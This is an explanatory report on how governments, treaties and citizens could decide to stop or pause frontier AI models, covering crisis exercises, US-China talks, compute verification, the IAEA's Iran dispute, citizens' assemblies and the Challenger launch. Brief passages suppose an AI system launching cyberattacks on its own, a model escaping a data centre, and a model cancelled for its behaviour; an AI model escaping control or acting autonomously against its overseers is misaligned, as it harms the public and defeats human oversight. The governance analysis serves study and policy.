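Governments can rehearse making decisions under pressure. The best-documented AI exercise is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as leaders of governments and AI companies while the technology advances. In 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 games played over four years. Players often raced each other. They also reached international agreements, but had trouble making them robust. Hacking between teams strongly affected the games, and sudden crises could change a game's direction. These patterns come from facilitators' experience, not a controlled comparison, so the games do not give a reliable frequency for any outcome.

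RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, published in 2025, is closer to the situation of 12 June. Players took the roles of senior US national security officials during a wave of cyberattacks whose source was unclear. Their preferred response depended on whether they blamed a foreign state, criminals or an AI system acting on its own, so they needed fast technical analysis before choosing it. In June officials had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because they had to decide whether one jailbreak was a minor fault or a sign of something much worse.

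The US government has run its own exercises with industry. In June 2024 its cyber security agency, CISA, brought more than 50 specialists together for four hours to practise responding to an AI security incident. It held a second that September, and the two involved about 150 participants in total. The exercises led to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about such incidents, but seventeen months later Amazon's warning still went to the Treasury Secretary by phone.

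A game can provide good evidence of a gap in a decision process. If none of the players knows who can lift an order, the designers have found a real problem, even in a single run. But a game is poor evidence of how often something will happen, because the designers choose the crisis and the players know it will end the same day. No player risks losing a share sale or being prosecuted. Many are also volunteers who were already interested in AI risk, and they may behave more cautiously than a cabinet secretary or chief executive would.

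Governments do not always fix the problems that their exercises reveal. In 2019 the US health department led Crimson Contagion, an exercise about an influenza pandemic that involved 12 states and many federal agencies. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and much of that confusion remained when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

Designers could make AI exercises more informative by comparing procedures. They could give many teams the facts of 12 June and tell a random half that any order would expire after 14 days and that a judge would see the evidence. If those teams asked for Amazon's report sooner than the others, or chose to block one technique instead of a whole model, that would be some evidence that an expiry date changes how officials decide.

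## How could rival states decide together?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other about incidents. They have no shared procedure for stopping a model in either country. Researchers have proposed several, most of them borrowed from arms control.

### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's May 2026 visit to China that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations. A dispute over tariffs could therefore interrupt the AI talks.

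Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published a list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists, which hardly differ. The two countries will exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

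The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but official Chinese statements have continued to call it AI. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution when one government describes what both have agreed.

The channel still lacks most parts of a decision process. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents and said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen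 after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

A channel also works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

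When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they mostly added spoken statements. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not present this as a joint commitment. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two discussed superintelligence without defining it.

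The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) differ on the agreement's scope. One covers "any military decisions", the other only a "major military operation", which might leave out a drone strike on a single truck. AsiaOne attributes the agreement only to Bessent, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it will work. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put that agreement in writing.

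### Four proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries instead of companies. Its inspectors would check whether each country's own regulator enforces the standards. If a country failed, the members would stop importing goods made with its AI, and could stop selling it chips. Customs officers would enforce these restrictions, so the agency would need no police. The threat would be much stronger against a small country than against the United States or China.

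States could also build the most advanced AI together. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global network of communications satellites, as a model. Its members voted in proportion to their investment. The American member initially held about 61 per cent of the votes, but major decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more, so it could block any decision but could not make major ones alone. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a rival network. China would probably do the same if offered a minor share in an American AI project.

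A conditional pause lets work continue until a danger sign appears. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that sets a level of computing power above which development needs close oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models, their security and the companies' governance, and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. States can agree to this more easily than to an immediate halt, because they give up nothing on the day they sign. But the institutes would have to agree that the danger sign had appeared, and Astra's results showed that a phrase like "many hardened systems" leaves a lot of room for argument.

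Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, want states to stop developing superintelligence first. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². Owners of more than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022), or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored sites. The draft would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

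| | Who can call a decision | How votes count | What inspectors examine | After a breach | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Inspectors or a board member | Majority of a board, if it copies the nuclear agency | National regulators | Loss of certificate, then of trade | Costs the same as a breach |
| Joint project | Any board member | By investment, if it copies Intelsat | The project, and any secret rivals | Loss of access to the models | Staff take their knowledge home |
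| Conditional pause | The safety institutes | For members to settle; none if the trigger is automatic | Large models, security and company governance | For members to settle | Needs a long notice period, or a state could leave as the pause begins |
| MIRI draft | Nobody needs to: the halt starts with the treaty | Members decide whether to loosen it | Chips, data centres and research | From sanctions up to destroying hardware | Allowed on notice, but the others may still act against a dangerous project |

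The MIRI draft would require more of states before a crisis than the other proposals, and it relies less on decisions made during one. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Who can block, and who loses the vote

If a stop requires unanimity, any member can block it, and no member has to accept a decision it opposed. Under majority voting, no single member can block a stop, and even the United States or China can be outvoted. With an automatic trigger there is no vote, so power moves to whoever wrote the trigger and whoever measures whether it has been met.

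Suppose five states vote on a stop that the evidence supports, and each has a 90 per cent chance of voting for it, independently of the others. All five vote for it only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), while at least three do so 99 per cent of the time. Real states do not vote independently, and the country whose company would have to stop is the most likely to refuse, which makes a unanimity rule even less likely to approve the stop.

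Under majority voting, four states could outvote the one that owns the data centres, but they would still need its cooperation, and it may leave the agreement. Under a workable rule for AI, most decisions would probably need the support of both the United States and China, which would give each a veto over them.

Requiring a vote to stop an action, rather than to approve it, can weaken a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, 30 of the 51 council members must approve an inspection. A suspect with a dozen allies on each council could not stop the chemical inspection, but it could stop the nuclear one if another ten members abstained, leaving at most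 29 votes in favour.

No state is known to have requested a surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. Governments are reluctant to accuse each other, and they expect an accusation in return. An automatic trigger avoids this problem because no government has to make the accusation. But it can go off by mistake, so states would want a quick way to cancel it, which would again require a vote.

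It also makes sense to use different rules for stopping and resuming. A few states could be enough to call a short stop, but extending it would require a larger majority. Otherwise China could call a halt whenever an American company pulled ahead, or the United States could do so whenever a Chinese company did, and keep it going with a single vote.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because few companies can make the advanced ones and a large training run needs thousands of them. An H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, which is why the draft lets people keep that many. A thousand would take about 29 days and draw about as much power as a large office building, so a hidden site of that size would be hard to spot from its electricity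 use.

At a site that inspectors know about, they could check how the owner uses the chips without reading its secrets. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model's weights at that moment.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run.
3. Inspectors pick some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
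4. On computers that both sides trust, they rerun parts of the recorded training and see whether the fingerprints match.

If 1 per cent of the chips are doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But inspectors can't sample chips that are missing from their list.

A count of AI chips may miss many of them. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) give a central estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If these had all been H100s in one place, 140,000 of them could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. They were scattered among many buyers, but the estimate shows how large an error in the count could be. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. AsiaOne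 reported that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres in November 2026 because Chinese organisations could rent computing power there.

Inspectors would therefore need several sources of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that could make up for each other's failures: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. It finds that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat it. The employees who signed the letter on pacing in July 2026 were still asking governments to get such tools built.

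Even good monitoring equipment would leave gaps. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing answers, so it looks much like serving customers. A state that steals a model doesn't need a new training run. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given ability had halved every eight months for earlier language models. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow after 27 months what once took 10²⁷. States would have to keep lowering the limit or police research itself, which would be hard because a new idea may fit on one page.

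If inspectors do all of this correctly, they will know how much training took place but not whether the resulting model is safe, which is hard to determine even for evaluators inside the company.

### How long the nuclear agency took over Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. Its best-documented dispute began on 14 August 2002, when an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. Agency inspectors had not discovered them. Iran could argue that it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because the rules it had accepted required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

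| Date | Step | Days since the disclosure | Same interval after GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2003 | The agency's head reports 18 years of concealment | 453 | June 2024 |
| 24 September 2005 | The board finds Iran in non-compliance | 1,137 | April 2026 |
| 4 February 2006 | The board votes to report Iran to the UN Security Council | 1,270 | September 2026 |
| 23 December 2006 | The Council imposes its first sanctions | 1,592 | July 2027 |

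Nearly two thirds of the time before the February 2006 vote came after the report on concealment. Inspectors were still learning new facts, but much of the delay was political. The agency's statute obliges its board of 35 states to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but does not define the term or set a deadline. In November 2003 the United States wanted to refer Iran at once. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and feared that a referral would end the suspension, so the board "deplored" the breaches without calling them non-compliance. The compromise lasted until Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. The following month the board voted 22 to 1 to find Iran in non-compliance, with Russia and China among the 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and Russia and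 China voted in favour.

Under majority voting, Iran's supporters could not block the referral. But Russia and China each had a veto in the Security Council, and the first sanctions took another ten months.

If an AI board took as long to act, the suspect model would be obsolete by the time of the vote, and the danger would come from its successors. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra went on sale 1,269 days later, one day less than the IAEA board took to refer Iran. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 470-fold in that time. At AISI's older, slower rate, it would grow 37-fold.

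The slow diplomacy did keep Iran's enrichment suspended for about two years while the talks went on. An AI agreement could tolerate a long argument if the disputed training run were paused until it was settled. If the run continued, even a month might be too long. So the rule for what happens to the run before a decision may matter more than the number of votes needed to reach one. That rule has to be in the treaty from the start, since a state already under suspicion would have little reason to accept it.

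Negotiators later found a way around the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China called the step invalid, so even an automatic rule can be contested after it has run. The process was still much faster than in 2006. The EU has used a similar reversed vote in its budget rules.

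### Would states bind themselves?

Sceptics doubt that a government that believes AI will decide the balance of power would let a foreign board switch off its best model. Even if it signs an agreement, it may cheat or leave. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. The United States gave six months' notice and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

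The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test an already fragile détente.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that fear of sabotage would restrain rival states without a treaty. They expect a state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Each state would decide alone, based on what its spies had reported, and a mistake could start a war. Each would also need much the same knowledge of its rival's data centres that inspections would provide more safely.

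The main reply to the sceptics is that losing control of an AI would hurt the country that built it as well as its rivals. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, a joint pause at 5 and a catastrophe at −100. If its rival has paused, racing on gives it an average of 10 − 110*d*, where *d* is the chance that its own AI escapes control. Racing beats pausing only if *d* is below about 4.5 per cent. A government that believes the risk is higher than this has a selfish reason to keep the agreement even without the threat of punishment, which the companies in the two-company game did not have.

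But this works only while the government believes that its rival has stopped too. If the rival is racing, the danger exists whatever the government does, and it may as well try to win. Shared fear therefore makes inspection more useful but does not replace it. Governments also have to be frightened at the same time. A leader who puts *d* at 1 per cent will race, and Trump said nothing in Shenzhen to suggest that he would put it much higher.

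The Cold War gives some support to both sides. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer. In 1987 they agreed to let each other's inspectors into missile bases. Their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, after almost six years without inspections. Those had stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. The two rivals did bind themselves for decades, but their first agreements followed a crisis that frightened both, and they took another 24 years after the hotline to agree to missile base inspections.

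Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree on which AI incidents require one government to call the other, and how soon. Neither side would have to give up chips or open its data centres to inspectors. If they cannot agree on that, they are unlikely to agree on a common inspectorate soon.

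## What part can the public have?

Executives, officials and heads of state make nearly all the decisions about frontier models, and most Americans are uneasy about the pace. In October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults told pollsters that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The public could have four different roles:

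- *Set values or limits in advance.* Before a model exists, people say which harms they will not accept and who has to prove what.
- *Advise on a particular decision.* A panel tells Larch, the invented developer, whether to release Larch 5, and Larch may ignore it.
- *Approve the decision.* Larch cannot go ahead until voters or their representatives agree.
- *Hold the deciders to account.* People examine a decision afterwards and can punish or remove whoever made it badly.

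On frontier AI, ordinary people have so far set values and given advice, mostly in experiments whose results nobody had to follow.

### Public rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. It screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.
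2. Participants learned that the results would help train a chatbot. They voted on short statements and could add their own after 30 votes. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they thought training could not achieve, which left 275 statements.
4. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. It scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed.
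5. The researchers trained one model on the top statements and another on Anthropic's own rules.

The scoring kept a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scored 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723, while 86 per cent support in both groups was enough to pass. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than the other model and was about as good at language and maths.

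So public input did not harm the product. But participants chose only how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build a stronger one. The company also did not have to keep their rules. The political theorist Hélène Landemore points out that a small internal team, with help from outside experts and the model itself, wrote the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 (Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*).

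OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that every guideline one team produced with US participants, even on vaccine information, had over 72 per cent support from Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. OpenAI promised a system for building public input into its models. Landemore, who advised the programme, says the programme fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

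One early pilot did concern release decisions. In June 2023 OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project had Americans rank the risks of AI, and OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the ranking would inform tests and release criteria. Three years later, OpenAI relied on staff and outside experts to set its new pass marks in biology. Experts are the right people to set a pass mark, but deciding which dangers to test for is partly a question of values.

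### Forty people in Switzerland

A citizens' assembly is a group, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, that hears evidence, debates it and makes recommendations. French-speaking Switzerland held one on AI in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and got 734 replies. Of these, 177 people were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery picked 40. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents, and the lottery partly corrected for this.

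The members heard from a professor, two members of parliament and a specialist from a technology association, then agreed on 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human work and an independent body to audit ethical practice. They also wanted limits on AI's power to decide by itself, but none of the proposals specifies when a developer must stop. No authority had promised to act on the proposals.

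The members rated the organisers as highly neutral and, on average, left with a more favourable view of AI. However, the organiser was an AI research centre, the main lecturer worked there, and one proposal asked for lasting funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. That proposal may well be sensible, but an assembly on whether to release a frontier model would need an organiser with less to gain.

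Governments have begun to take an interest in public deliberation on AI. California's state government runs an online deliberation on AI's effects on work and society (Gardels, *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*). An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*).

Official backing does not guarantee results, though. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected three of the 149 as soon as he received them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, reports that more than 60 per cent of the proposals are now in policy. In 2021 the convention's members rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10. The difference between these assessments probably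 depends in part on whether a weakened proposal counts as adopted.

### What would count as buy-in?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". This would give the public much more than an advisory role. The statement now has over 71,000 signatures. It does not specify which public has to agree, how to measure its agreement, or how much agreement counts as strong.

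The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to this vagueness. He would have accepted a plain "never", but could not see how research would proceed under a ban that lasts until someone proves safety. He also thought that enforcing such a ban would take a global body with dangerous power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz, who recounts the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, signed to make opposition visible, leaving the details for later. That is a fair defence of a petition, but a law would need the details.

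*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), the institute's own poll, surveyed 2,000 US adults and classed 64 per cent as "not bought in" on superhuman AI. These were the 30 per cent who would never allow it and about 34 per cent who would allow it once somebody confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The statement's first condition already requires that confirmation. If it came, and people believed it, support might be anywhere from 50 to 66 per cent, depending on how many of the 16 per cent whom the pollsters called ambiguous were in favour. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone who did not choose development "as quickly as possible", including some who were content to leave it to normal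 business.

Poll results also depend on wording. In September 2026 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. The same month, 68 per cent of voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Respondents can also support conflicting policies. Bryson Gillette's respondents liked both regulating AI like medicines, with extensive testing first, and regulating it like software. Each was more popular than an immediate pause, which had 64 per cent support. A poll can show that public support is missing, but a favourable poll would be weak grounds for an irreversible step.

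| Procedure | Who decides | What they learn first | Time | Can it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | One or two thousand people | A few sentences | Days | No |
| Legislature | Elected members | Hearings and lobbying | Months or years | Yes |
| Referendum | Everyone who votes | A campaign | Months | Yes, where the law provides for it |
| Assembly | Usually 40 to 150 people | Days of evidence and debate | Weeks or months | Only if someone with power agrees beforehand |

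Legislatures have the best claim to bind a company, because voters can remove legislators. But it is hard to vote for a position on superintelligence, because an election covers everything from taxes to war, and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party is better on AI.

In a referendum, everyone votes on one question. Voters have already used local referendums to decide where AI companies can build. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests and approved five outright bans. These votes give the public real power, but only over land use. A voter may object to the noise or the electricity bill and have no view on superintelligence, and the company can build in the next county.

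Money can also sway a referendum. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and won with 59 per cent of the vote. A clear result does not always last either. In 1980 Swedes voted on three options for nuclear power, all of which would eventually have ended it. Parliament set a deadline of 2010, but six reactors are still running.

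Ireland combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum. In the assembly, 99 citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 studying the constitutional ban on abortion, and 64 per cent recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Parliament then put repeal of the ban to a referendum in May 2018, and 66 per cent of voters approved. The assembly helped work out the question, but the decision drew its authority from the vote of the whole electorate. The process took about 18 months, which is reasonable for a decision to build superintelligence. The United States has no national referendum, so Congress would have to take the final vote there, ideally after an assembly had published its findings. Since opinions change, the law should also specify when to consult the public again.

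### Is an assembly too slow?

For an emergency, yes. No assembly could have met between the call about Fable 5 and the letter that shut it down.

A planned release usually allows more time. OpenAI first warned about Astra's hacking ability 27 days before it released the model. The Swiss assembly did all its work within 16 days, though recruitment took longer. A panel recruited and briefed beforehand could have advised on Astra. A University of Edinburgh report, described in *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, recommends that Britain set up a permanent assembly. Its members would need to rotate, because companies would soon learn their names.

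The public could also help set limits in advance for officials to apply in an emergency. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay, proposes giving this role to citizens' assemblies. It argues that assemblies are good at judging values and acceptable risk, and at reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but that specialists should diagnose technical incidents.

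This division is less neat in practice. Suppose an assembly decides that Larch may not release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone has to turn that limit into a test score, and whoever does so makes much of the decision. If the assembly chose the score itself, it would soon be out of date. France's climate convention lasted about eight and a half months. At the latest rate AISI reports, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 3.5-fold in that time.

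An assembly would do better to settle questions whose answers last, such as whether an unclear test result should stop a release, whether a company may weaken its safeguards because a rival has, and how long patients should wait for a useful model so that testers can check it. People can answer these without technical knowledge such as how to break into a browser. OpenAI chose the cautious reading when Astra's results were ambiguous, and a public rule that doubt counts against release would have required that choice.

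Officials would still face cases that nobody foresaw. For example, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, a problem that capability limits would have missed. Officials should therefore publish how they turned the public's limits into tests, and the assembly should meet again, perhaps once a year, to check whether the tests reflect those limits.

### Secrets, experts and interested parties

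Some of the evidence about a frontier model would help attackers, and some is classified. Ordinary people can handle secrets, as they do on American federal grand juries, where 16 to 23 citizens hear evidence in private and decide whether to bring charges. But grand jurors hear almost only the prosecutor's side and rarely refuse to indict, so a secret panel on AI would need someone whose job is to argue against whoever is presenting the case. Accountability is easier afterwards, since much of the evidence stops being dangerous once a developer has fixed the flaw. But it still depends on the records being released, and the White House blacked out nearly all the substance of its testing framework.

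Members of an assembly depend on the experts they hear, so whoever picks the experts has a lot of influence. Letting opposing sides each choose some witnesses, and letting members call their own, would reduce that influence. A company or a foreign state could flood an open online consultation with fake participants. *Democratising AI alignment* calls this possibly one of the most critical unresolved risks. Choosing participants by lottery from an official register mostly prevents it.

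Landemore's plan for moving quickly creates a further conflict of interest. She would begin with a global consultation through the big chatbots, which could produce a draft within months, and refine the draft later through online debates and citizens' assemblies. The consultation would therefore rely on the companies' own models to ask people how to govern those companies, and to summarise the answers. Landemore concedes that such models often express more extreme values than the average person in the countries surveyed, and suggests using several models so that there is a record of where their outputs differ. Independent researchers could also publish a sample of the raw answers for comparison with the summaries.

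An assembly also disbands when its work is done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars should pay more attention to enduring publics than to temporary groups chosen by lottery. This argument is strong on accountability, because a party, a union or a campaign group is still there a year later to complain that a company ignored the proposals, and can persuade legislators to vote against the company or customers to leave it.

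### People in countries that do not build AI

Most people live outside the United States and China and have no vote in either country. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory of the superintelligence statement, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. The interests of people outside the two countries may also differ from those of Western campaigners. Landemore expects more emphasis on privacy and precaution in the West, and more on development and control of data in Africa and India. A pause that delays a cheap AI medical adviser does more harm where there are few doctors.

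*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly to help slow the AI race. Landemore and Tang think the race is less like a prisoner's dilemma than a "stag hunt", in which each side would rather cooperate if it could trust the others to do so. Evaluators could check whether laboratories keep to a slower pace, but they cannot reassure a rival if the laboratories being checked hire them and define the thresholds. An assembly independent of companies and governments might be able to give an account that all sides believe.

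A global citizens' assembly could at least write limits that no competitor had designed for its own advantage. But if 100 seats were divided by population, about 4 would go to Americans, 17 to Chinese and 18 to Indians, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to obey such an assembly. For now, other governments can mainly control what companies sell in their own markets, as the EU does, but that would not protect their citizens from a model that escapes from a data centre in Texas.

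## How have rules held under pressure in other fields?

Most formal processes for frontier AI are only a few years old, and few have faced a hard test. Space flight, aviation, medicine, banking and public finance have had rules for risky decisions for much longer, and investigators in each field have examined what people did when a rule became inconvenient.

### The Challenger launch

By 1986 NASA had a four-level procedure for deciding whether a space shuttle was ready to fly. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and the certificates went up through project managers and the programme manager to a senior official at headquarters, about two weeks before launch. A meeting the day before launch dealt with anything new. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA went through these steps for Challenger's final flight. The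 shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The fault was in a joint of one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to hold back hot gas. On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight. Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. In a teleconference that evening, they advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

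NASA's managers objected. One, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joint, and that a new one might prevent any launch until April. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. During that time, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then approved the launch, although their engineers still opposed it.

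Contractors normally had to prove that they were ready to fly. Lund testified about that night: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove it. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched if he had known of the engineers' limit.

Better evidence was available. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. When the flights without damage are included, the record shows damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300 (35 ÷ 10,626). This overstates the case a little,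 because anyone looking for a pattern can choose the dividing line that shows it best, but the pattern was still a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

### How damage became normal

The designers expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned away 53 thousandths of an inch of one. NASA kept flying. By 1984 its managers argued that such damage was acceptable because analysis predicted a loss of at most 90 thousandths, and a test ring had held with 95 thousandths missing. That left a margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985 a ring in another joint lost 171 thousandths. Engineers blamed a weak leak test and increased the test pressure, and the flights continued.

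Mulloy responded to the 1985 damage by imposing a "launch constraint", which was meant to hold up flights until NASA had solved the problem or found good reason to think it would not recur. But he could waive it, and he did so for six flights in a row. His superiors did not know the constraint existed. In December a Thiokol engineer asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed while his team was still trying to fix it. When the Rogers Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch.

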